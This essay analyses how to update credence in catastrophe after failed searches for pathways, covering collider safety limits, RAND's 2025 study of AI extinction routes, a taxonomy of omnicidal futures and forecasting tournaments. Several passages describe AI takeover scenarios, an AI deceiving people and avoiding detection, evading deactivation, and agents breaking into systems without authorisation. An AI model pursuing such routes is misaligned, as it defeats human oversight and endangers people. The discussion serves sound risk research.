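The Moon limits show how this works. Jaffe and colleagues in effect set each of them at the level of risk where one would expect cosmic rays to have made one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far. If the true risk is r times the limit, then:

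probability that the Moon survives = e⁻ʳ

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the risk is exactly at the limit, the Moon had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only modest evidence against a risk that high. If the risk is ten times the limit, the Moon's chance of surviving was less than 1 in 20,000, so its survival practically rules that risk out. If the risk is a tenth of the limit, the Moon's chance of surviving was 90%, so its survival is almost no evidence against a risk that low. Someone whose credence was already far below the limit should hardly change it.

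A limit can also be too high to be reassuring. Kent argued that people who rely on a limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. A risk equal to the limit from the stars would be at least as bad as an experiment certain to kill 120 people, which nobody would have approved. Kent also compared this limit with British rules for nuclear waste, which try to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to the whole world population gives a maximum yearly risk of about 1 in 10¹⁵.

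Álvaro de Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit on the risk by the world's population. But he, Dar and Heinz had made a worse mistake in their paper by concluding that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Over that time, their upper limit on the expected number of dangerous strangelets rises to about one, which would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth. Jaffe's group originally wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

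Kent's comparison with 120 deaths is about whether to run the experiment, which also depends on its benefits. It doesn't show that credence in a disaster should be 2 in 100 million. If the theoretical arguments are sound, they are a good reason for a much lower credence.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including the chance that an argument is unsound. X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given":

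P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report provides only P(X|A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose that it puts this at one in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and that the risk would then be 1 in 10,000:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

The result is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. About 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so halving the reported risk would barely change the total, while checking the argument would change it much more. For a reported risk of 10%, the same correction would make almost no difference.

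One objection is that a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues reply that when the reported risk is tiny, almost any other value would be higher.

#### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on error rates from several fields:

- Scientific journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. A statistical model suggested that this would rise to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
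- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, largely from rounding or copying.
- Hospital staff gave the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, although they knew that mistakes could kill.

None of these figures measures the probability that a safety argument fails. Most rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the world may also be more careful than most. But the analysis by Dar and colleagues depends on about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one error. That is more than a million times the upper limit they calculated for the yearly risk.

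P(X|not A) is even harder to estimate. It depends on what else the person knows, including any failed searches. If a proof that a catastrophe is impossible turns out to be wrong, the credence goes back to what it was without the proof, which may be very low.

A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Physicists tried to give two such arguments for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would quickly evaporate, and that if they didn't, similar black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars. The safety case for RHIC also combined theory with observations, but Kent warned that these were not independent, because the limits from observation relied on some of the same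 theory.

#### The missing lithium reaction

The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb of 1954 exploded with far more force than its designers had predicted because their calculation left out a reaction. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. It did react, and according to Ord and colleagues it supplied most of the explosion's energy.

The designers knew the relevant theory and that lives were at stake, but they added up only the reactions they thought would matter. Their calculation therefore had the same weakness as a mechanic's incomplete list of faults. They could instead have calculated the energy released if every nucleus in the bomb reacted, including those they thought were inert. This would have been a poor prediction, but it could not have been too low. The Los Alamos calculation on the atmosphere was closer to this method,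 because it deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react.

An argument that starts from a constraint can still be wrong. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used the rate at which a hot body cools to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. His calculation left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

### Constraints on a catastrophe caused by AI

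No known law of physics rules out every catastrophe that AI could cause, so arguments from physics can exclude only some of the pathways. Suppose someone has a 10% credence in an AI catastrophe, and four of those percentage points depend on certain methods. If a new calculation makes those methods a hundred times less likely, the person's total credence should fall to about 6.3%. Further calculations about the same methods can't bring it below 6.25%.

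A pathway may require too much energy to be possible. Boiling the oceans, for example, would take about six million years of humanity's present energy use. A superintelligent AI would need as much energy as anyone else, so the limit applies however clever it is. But energy limits constrain a process much less if it draws fuel from its surroundings, as a fire or an infection does. To rule out a catastrophe of that kind, someone would have to show that the process dies out, as the physicists at Los Alamos did for burning nitrogen.

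**Materials.** The atmosphere weighs about 5 million billion tonnes, so adding one part per million of any gas, by weight, would take 5 billion tonnes of it, more than half the weight of the coal that the world mines in a year. This rules out many schemes for poisoning all the air at once, but not releasing a poison only where people live or spreading something that copies itself. One can also compare what a method needs with existing stocks, as the research organisation RAND has done for nuclear weapons.

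If a pathway needs thousands of new factories, engineers can estimate how soon anyone could build them. Their estimate could show that the pathway is very unlikely within five years, but it would be little evidence about the next fifty. It is also less secure than a limit from physics, because it assumes that construction will stay about as slow as it is now. An AI might speed up construction or use factories that people had already built for other reasons.

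People live on remote islands, at polar research stations and aboard submarines, so a pathway to extinction has to reach all of them or destroy something they all need. This rules out any single event whose effects stay within one region, but not a slow change to the whole planet, an AI that spends years looking for survivors, or a disaster that kills most people and leaves the rest too scattered to recover.

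None of these limits does much to rule out a permanent loss of human control. An AI could gain power with very little energy or material of its own if people let it use theirs, and it wouldn't have to reach the remote islands.

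## A worked case: RAND's 2025 search for routes to extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, thought pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible dangers than AI, but he proposed a project to work out whether AI could cause human extinction. He, Lathrop and Moon published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it.

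In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains how the RAND researchers limited their search. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so a collapse of society with survivors did not qualify. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, so finding a pathway would show only that extinction was possible.

### Three routes and three different results

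The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which people often name as threats to human existence.

RAND found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

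This argument rests on physical constraints, so it applies however the AI starts the war. Its weakest part is the comparison with the meteor, because nobody knows how much ash it would take to kill everyone. The team also thought that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their warning that this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions, or if AI gained unauthorised access. The conclusion about extinction would still hold after that change, but it would be less secure if countries built many more warheads.

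Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand would be enough for humanity to recover eventually. But the team judged that engineered pathogens could probably be far deadlier than natural ones. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them after the people who kept its electricity and computers running had died. The researchers could not tell whether extinction by this route was likely, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

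The third route was geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate. The team did not think ordinary global warming would kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team concluded that enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they added that it was "unclear" how AI would help bring it about.

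From the three routes they drew up a list of four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. He also thinks that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

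### How the press reported it

Many readers know the study as the one that found no pathway to extinction. Infobae's *Extinción humana por IA, ¿realidad o mito?* (2025) reported that Vermeer thinks fears of AI doom lack solid foundations under scientific scrutiny, and also described the results for pathogens and greenhouse gases. Playtech's *Poate inteligența artificială să provoace dispariția oamenilor?* said RAND's clear conclusion was that human extinction from AI is "extremely improbable". ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* ran under the headline "AI probably won't kill us all", and its text names pandemics as a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

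Nuclear war was the only case in which the team found no plausible pathway to extinction. They left the pathogen route open and described geoengineering as a possible counterexample to their own hypothesis.

Vermeer did write that it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone, which may be where the headlines came from. But something very hard isn't necessarily very unlikely. Hundreds of people climb Everest every year because they are determined and well equipped. Estimating the probability of extinction also requires knowing how capable future AI systems will be and whether any of them will try to cause it, and the team did not estimate either. Vermeer says they were sceptical of the value of forecasts of extinction by 2100, which often put the chance between 0% and 10%.

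He also argues against shutting down AI development, because he thinks people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". This argument doesn't imply that RAND considers the risk negligible, since someone with a credence of 5% in extinction could accept it and someone with a credence of 1% could reject it.

Whether the team found a pathway depends on the standard. Their own standard required AI to be conclusively a threat, and they came close to meeting it but did not claim to have done so. Geoengineering seems to meet the more moderate standard that would have accepted the atomic bomb in 1935, with AI's role as the identified gap. The pathogen route may meet it too, depending on whether reaching isolated communities counts as a gap or as a step that would fail.

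### Dividing a prior among the routes

Suppose a reader had a 5% credence in extinction caused by AI before hearing of the study. They divide that 5% by how they think extinction would happen: 20% of it through nuclear weapons, 35% through pathogens, 5% through geoengineering and 40% through any other means. These shares are invented, and readers should choose their own before looking at RAND's results.

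Start with the nuclear result alone. Suppose that if AI is going to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, a search like RAND's would miss the pathway 20% of the time. If AI is going to cause extinction in some other way, there is probably no nuclear pathway to find, so the search of that route fails almost every time. The probability of the failure, if extinction is coming, is:

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84

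If extinction is not coming, the search also fails almost every time, provided unused nuclear pathways to extinction are very unlikely (e near zero). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.84, and the reader's credence falls from 5% to about 4.2%.

A more thorough search of the nuclear route would have lowered the credence only slightly further. Even if RAND had been certain to find any nuclear pathway that existed, the credence would still be 4.0%, because ruling out a route can remove no more than that route's share, and the nuclear route accounted for only one of the original five percentage points. The table shows the credence after the nuclear result for other shares and miss rates, always from a prior of 5%.

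| Nuclear share of the prior | Miss rate 0 | Miss rate 0.2 | Miss rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.1% |

RAND's work should greatly reassure someone who had always pictured an AI catastrophe as a nuclear war, but someone who had hardly considered nuclear weapons learns almost nothing from it, however good it was.

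#### Is 0.2 the right miss rate?

A low miss rate is reasonable for an argument based on the number of warheads and the area of farmland. But other experts disagree with RAND about this route. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* has since named nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI as the two threats with "extinction potential" this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission considers both unlikely, and its main worry about a nuclear war is a famine that would affect every region of the world.

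A famine in every region could still leave some people alive in each, so the two groups may disagree less than their wording suggests. RAND's researchers pointed out that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that the risk of extinction could therefore remain high. A reader who gives these points some weight might raise the miss rate to 0.5.

The same reader should also raise e, because such a pathway would have existed for decades without ending in extinction. With e at 0.5 for this route, whether or not extinction comes by some other means, the likelihood ratio is:

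0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.93

The credence then falls only to 4.7%.

Routes can also overlap, and the researchers wrote that a capable adversary might "employ multiple methods together". Showing that nuclear weapons could not kill everyone by themselves doesn't rule out plans that combine them with other methods. If a quarter of the reader's nuclear share belongs to such plans, RAND's result applies only to the other three quarters, and with the original miss rate the credence falls to 4.4% instead of 4.2%. Giving combinations their own row is safest.

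### Counting the routes left open

A reader who lowers their credence because of the nuclear result must also count the other two results, which raise it. A genuine find multiplies the odds of that route by 1 ÷ e, so how much the reader's credence rises depends on what it was before.

Suppose the reader had thought that, if nobody ever made the planet uninhabitable with greenhouse gases, there was only a one in three chance that anybody could. RAND's result then multiplies their credence in that route by about three. For pathogens, a factor of 1.2 may be enough, because most people already suspected that an engineered disease might be able to kill everyone, and RAND only failed to rule it out. If the team's finding on one route has no bearing on the others, the reader can multiply their credence in each route separately.

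| Outcome | Before | Multiply by | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by nuclear weapons | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Extinction by pathogens | 1.75 | 1.2 | 2.10 |
| Extinction by geoengineering | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Extinction by other means | 2.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| No extinction caused by AI | 95.00 | 1 | 95.00 |
| Total | 100.00 | | 100.05 |

The four kinds of extinction now add up to 5.05 out of 100.05, or 5.0%, which is where the reader started. With these numbers, the two open routes raise the total by about as much as the closed one lowers it. Less of the 5.0% now comes from nuclear weapons, and more comes from gases.

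Readers who had divided the 5% differently should move in different directions. One who had put 60% of it on nuclear weapons, 20% on pathogens, 5% on geoengineering and 15% on other means would fall to 3.4%. One who had put only 5% of it on nuclear weapons and 50% on pathogens, with the other two shares as in the table, would rise to 5.8%.

The factor of three for geoengineering is the most doubtful of these numbers. Because the researchers could not say how AI would help, their result is better evidence that people could destroy themselves this way than that AI will do it. Halving the factor to 1.5 lowers the first reader's final credence to 4.7%. But the team were sceptics who expected to find nothing, which makes their result stronger evidence.

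#### Requirements that several routes share

Ruling out one route lowers the credence less than showing that AI will lack something every route requires. If all four kinds of extinction required an AI that could run without people, evidence that halved the chance of an AI having that ability would lower the reader's original 5% to 2.6%. Ruling out the nuclear route entirely would lower it only to 4.0%.

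*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of both sides of the AI debate, describes how some sceptics rely on this requirement. They argue that superintelligence will probably arrive while AI still depends on human infrastructure, so an AI that caused civilisation to collapse would stop working too, and some people would survive. This is a good argument against extinction soon after the first superintelligence appears. It is weaker over several decades, since an AI could wait until robots were able to maintain it.

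The requirement to survive without human maintainers may not apply to every route either. It was on the team's general list, but according to The Sociable, their minimum list for geoengineering was only the objective of causing extinction, large-scale manufacturing and concealment. A reader should therefore check which routes a requirement applies to before using it to reduce the whole 5%.

### If an AI took control first

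Soon after the report appeared, people who study existential risk objected that the team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. They argued that anyone who assumes it would is guessing the plans of something much cleverer than themselves.

The objection is right about the study's coverage, but it does not weaken the nuclear result, because counting warheads does not require guessing an AI's plans. The researchers did not claim to have examined every route, so a reader would be wrong to treat their study of three routes as a failed search for all of them. In the table above, other means keep their two percentage points whatever RAND found, because the team did not examine them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about any chain of events that leads to disaster. Blocking a step that the chain needs lowers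 the risk from that chain, but one has to examine the alternatives before saying anything about the overall risk.

The critics' other objection is that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a country they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with a population of 9 million, surrendered. An AI might likewise need to kill or disable only a small part of humanity to gain control. It could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time, or simply allow it to happen.

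This criticism is partly unfair to RAND, because the team had said they were studying extinction, and losing control is a different event. Sienicki and Sienicki also think extinction needs its own argument, because even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill people scattered all over the world. The Dutch example is limited too, since the government escaped to London and continued the war from there, and the occupation ended after five years. For the comparison to support a claim about extinction, the AI's control would have to be permanent.

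But control also matters as a step towards extinction, which is what RAND was studying. Most of the obstacles the team identified would hinder an AI that had to act in secret in a world run by people. An AI that was already in charge would have less need to hide. It could search for isolated communities over many years and keep human workers until it had machines to replace them. The limits of existing nuclear weapons would remain, at least until it built more weapons.

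A reader who finds this convincing should give "an AI takes control and kills people later" its own row and move credence into it from the other rows, so that nothing is counted twice. If this reduced the nuclear share from 20% to 10%, the nuclear result alone would lower a credence of 5% only to 4.6%.

### A taxonomy sorted by intent

Two months after the RAND report, Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, published *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?". The paper defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, sorts cases into five categories by who, if anyone, intended the killing, and illustrates each category with a short story.

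| Who intends to kill | Story | How far it overlaps with RAND's routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines come to dominate the economy, farming stops paying, and people starve | None |
| States | Automated armies escalate a border conflict into a world war | War, but with drones |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its government releases a disease | Pathogens |
| Individuals | A small group rehearses an attack in a simulated world | Depends on the weapon |
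| AI | AI systems take power, rule for a time, then use living things as raw material | None |

Critch and Tsimerman say their categories cover every possible omnicide, which is true by construction because either somebody intends to kill or nobody does. That doesn't mean their five stories cover every way it could happen. They chose to write about killing, so they leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. RAND sorted its three routes by physical means rather than intent, and they leave out the machine economy and the AI that rules first.

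The clearest disagreement seems to be about intent. RAND's researchers wrote that none of their three routes would plausibly end in extinction unless someone was seeking it, and Vermeer put that objective first among the four requirements. Critch and Tsimerman's first category, however, covers cases in which nobody wants anyone to die.

The two accounts are more compatible than they look. RAND's statement about intent covers only the three routes, and starvation in an economy run for machines is not one of them. Critch and Tsimerman also count a war as intentional if the people who started it meant to kill only some of the victims, whereas RAND meant an intention to kill everyone. In most of the five stories, some people may survive. The drone war kills almost everyone, the company's disease kills most people, and most of those who are left when farming ends die of hunger. Only the last story,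 in which the AI uses up the survivors along with the rest of the living world, clearly ends in extinction, the outcome RAND was looking for. One can consistently believe that AI could kill nearly everyone without anybody intending it, and that killing the rest would take a deliberate effort.

The taxonomy is most useful for the row that RAND left untouched. Experiments with incomplete fault trees showed that people tend to give too little credence to a category called "other", and the reader in the example had put 40% of their prior there without saying what it contained. Naming a machine economy and an AI that rules first might show them that 40% was too low. But naming possibilities also makes them feel likelier than they are, and each of these stories is a long chain of events that Critch and Tsimerman offer as something to avoid, without estimating its probability. If splitting up the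 row raises the reader's total above 5%, they should be able to say which possibility they had overlooked.

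## How forecasters of AI catastrophe weigh missing pathways

RAND's researchers examined routes to extinction without estimating how likely extinction was. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked both sceptics and worried experts how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and why. Its studies suggest that failing to find a pathway explains only a small part of the disagreement over AI risk.

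### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts, many of them on particular threats to humanity. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, revised them over four stages, and could win prizes for well-argued reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

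The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The medians were 12% and 2.13%, respectively, for a disaster in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute summarize the teams' written reasons and identify two core issues, whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to cause a catastrophe. Participants who doubted that AI would have a plausible way cited the difficulty of killing people in remote places. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Another thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down isolated tribes than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Participants on the other side listed microscopic robots,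 engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and one team added that an AI might invent technologies nobody has considered.

The teams had therefore found candidate pathways but disagreed about whether those would work. The standard for a successful pathway mattered a great deal, because one that left even 5,000 survivors would not have counted.

A survey after the tournament helps to separate the two issues. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that, by 2070, cheap AI would be able to fully replace human labour or would have transformed the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's from 2% to 6%. Timing affects both groups' estimates, but the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' when both assumed the same timing. The remaining disagreement is partly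 about pathways, but also about whether an AI would have harmful goals and whether people would keep it under control.

### Pairing sceptics with worried forecasters

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and holding video calls, and had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31 hours.

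The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The table gives the median answers to this and some related questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
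| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small changes in the first two rows had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of them gave the reaction of governments and the public to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and officials were starting to talk about regulation.

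Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that nobody should rely heavily on theory without real examples. A worried participant with the alias Yael listed the "lack of very concrete story for everybody dying" among the sceptics' best arguments. Another, Pascal, took the sceptics to mean that a story of how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability. By the averaging argument, a sceptic can't fully hold both views.

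Both groups also paid more attention to people like themselves. The median worried participant would have lowered their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. The median sceptic would not have changed theirs. A failed search by those researchers would therefore probably reassure worried forecasters much more than one by other people.

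### How much a failed search could explain

At the end of the study, the median sceptic put the odds of an existential catastrophe at about 1 to 832, and the median worried participant put them at 1 to 4, which is 208 times as high.

Suppose the sceptic and the worried participant started with the same prior and differ only because the sceptic lowered their odds after a failed search that the worried participant ignored. The failed search would need a likelihood ratio of 1/208. With an unused-pathway rate of 0.1, this requires a detection rate of 99.6%. A panel of varied specialists might achieve 60% at best, which gives a ratio of 0.43. That would explain a factor of a little over two and leave a factor of almost 90 unexplained.

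Some of the rest could come from physical constraints, such as the difficulty of reaching every island, but that difficulty mainly concerns the last survivors. When the question was whether AI would kill 60% of people, the sceptics' odds rose about eightfold, but the two groups still differed by a factor of 47. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement goes deeper than whether a very small number of people would survive.

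The answers about the next 1,000 years suggest that timing is a larger source of disagreement. The very bad outcomes in that question were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a steep fall in human well-being. A sceptic who gives such outcomes a 30% chance must think pathways to at least some of them exist. The median sceptic gave them only a 7.6% chance of happening before 2100, while the median worried participant gave them 35%.

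Several sceptics expected a delay between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that could take power from them. They mentioned slow progress in robotics, important tasks that would still need humans, and the time companies take to adopt new technology. These are reasons to expect a pathway to become possible late, and searching for pathways doesn't test them unless the people searching also consider when each step could happen.

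### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

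| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four outcomes was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than one would alone. In 2026 the institute thought its typical expert still underestimated how fast AI would improve.

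This record weakens one of the sceptics' reasons, that dangerous AI is a long way off, but it has no direct bearing on whether such an AI would have a way to kill everyone. The survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the record should matter. Even when superforecasters assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose only to 1%.

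One also can't simply trust whichever group predicts better, because superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both expected clean-energy technology to advance faster than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

### Looking for ways to survive

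Most of these arguments place the burden of proof on people who worry about AI catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne want to place it on sceptics instead. They start from two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction too. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of the premises is false, and they describe four ways one could be.

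| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI | Rapid progress so far, and the talent and money behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world would have to agree, although each country or company would gain by continuing |
| Alignment | The AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity | AI and people would compete for scarce resources, and people plan to control AI |
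| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

Humanity needs only one of the four stories to work. Cappelen and colleagues think an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out a significant risk. That depends on what counts as significant. If each story had a 68% chance of working when the ones before it had failed, the risk would be 1%. At 81% each, it would be about 0.1%, close to the median sceptic's estimate. Neither 68% nor 81% is absurd for a single story, but a sceptic would have to be that confident in every story, even after the earlier ones had failed.

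The burden of proof has no place in Bayes' rule, which treats a failed search for routes to survival like any other failed search. Let dₛ be the probability that a search finds a workable route to survival, given that humanity will survive. Let eₛ be the probability that such a route exists, given that the catastrophe will happen anyway because people fail to take it. If the search fails, the likelihood ratio for the catastrophe is:

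(1 − eₛ × dₛ) ÷ (1 − dₛ)

This ratio is the reciprocal of the earlier formula, so it is above 1 whenever the search had some chance of success and eₛ is below 1.

Suppose someone with a credence of 10% in a catastrophe searches for pathways to it and finds none. If the search has a detection rate of 0.3 and an unused-pathway rate of 0.1, their credence should fall to 7.4%. If they had instead searched only for routes to survival, with the same detection rate but an unused-route rate (eₛ) of 0.5, finding none should have raised it to 11.9%. If both searches fail, their credence should be 8.9%, provided the two results are independent once the outcome is known. Someone who does only one search will get a biased answer, and can choose the direction of the bias by choosing which search to do.

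Participants in the 2023 study did reason this way about survival. Stella, one of the worried group, argued that the technical problems of AI safety must be hard because many competent people had tried to solve them and made little progress. This failed search mostly concerns alignment, one of the four stories. It gives little information about whether research will stall or governments will ban it, much as RAND's nuclear result did not rule out the other routes to extinction.

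The study also lets us estimate how much such a failure should count. The median worried participant gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about alignment would agree on a theoretical solution. If that happened, their estimate of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%. If we treat these medians as one person's views, the averaging argument implies that the estimate should rise only to 26.2% if there is no such agreement by 2030.

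### If the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from past impacts and well-tested physics, but forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable record or theory, so their estimates are closer to personal impressions. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

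The institute's results support much of this. Nobody knows whether people who forecast accurately over three years also do so over 80, and several participants said this about themselves. One described a forecast as a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate". A law that applied at a risk of 3% but not at 1% would depend on a difference that no one can measure.

But unreliable numbers aren't evidence that the risk is low. If people learned that aliens would reach Earth in 20 years, they would have no past cases or tested theory for estimating the danger, but it would be foolish to ignore the news. Requiring a policy to be worthwhile at negligible risk also favors the low estimates. Someone equally unsure in both directions would also want to know how the policy performs if the risk is high.

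Someone who can't settle on a prior can still make use of a failed search. If they can only place their credence between 1% and 20%, a likelihood ratio of 0.7 changes the range to between 0.7% and 15%. The range is still wide, so reporting only its midpoint would be misleading.

Differences in forecasters' probabilities may also matter less to policy than the dispute suggests. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both superforecasters and experts in the tournament gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

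### Evidence for a single step

Many sceptics want demonstrations more than stories, and a demonstration usually supports only one step of a pathway. The simplest way to update the pathway's probability is to divide it by the step's probability before the demonstration.

Suppose a pathway has three steps: AI agents break into outside systems (50%), keep that access while people try to remove them (10%), and use it to cause a catastrophe (2%). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole pathway, 0.1%. If someone proves that agents can break in, the first probability rises to 100% and the product doubles to 0.2%. A person who had already put the first step at 95% would raise the product by only about a twentieth. The probabilities of the other two steps stay the same unless the proof also provides evidence about them.

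In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests. These cases are good evidence that such break-ins can happen, but not that an AI could keep its access for years, take control of factories or armies, or kill everyone.

A demonstration may also change how people behave. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants about a harder test, in which METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would have to conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. James, a sceptic, expected such a finding to make people strengthen their safeguards. Zoe, one of the worried participants, would have been a bit less worried overall after such a finding, because it would mean that the tests were good enough to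 catch the danger.

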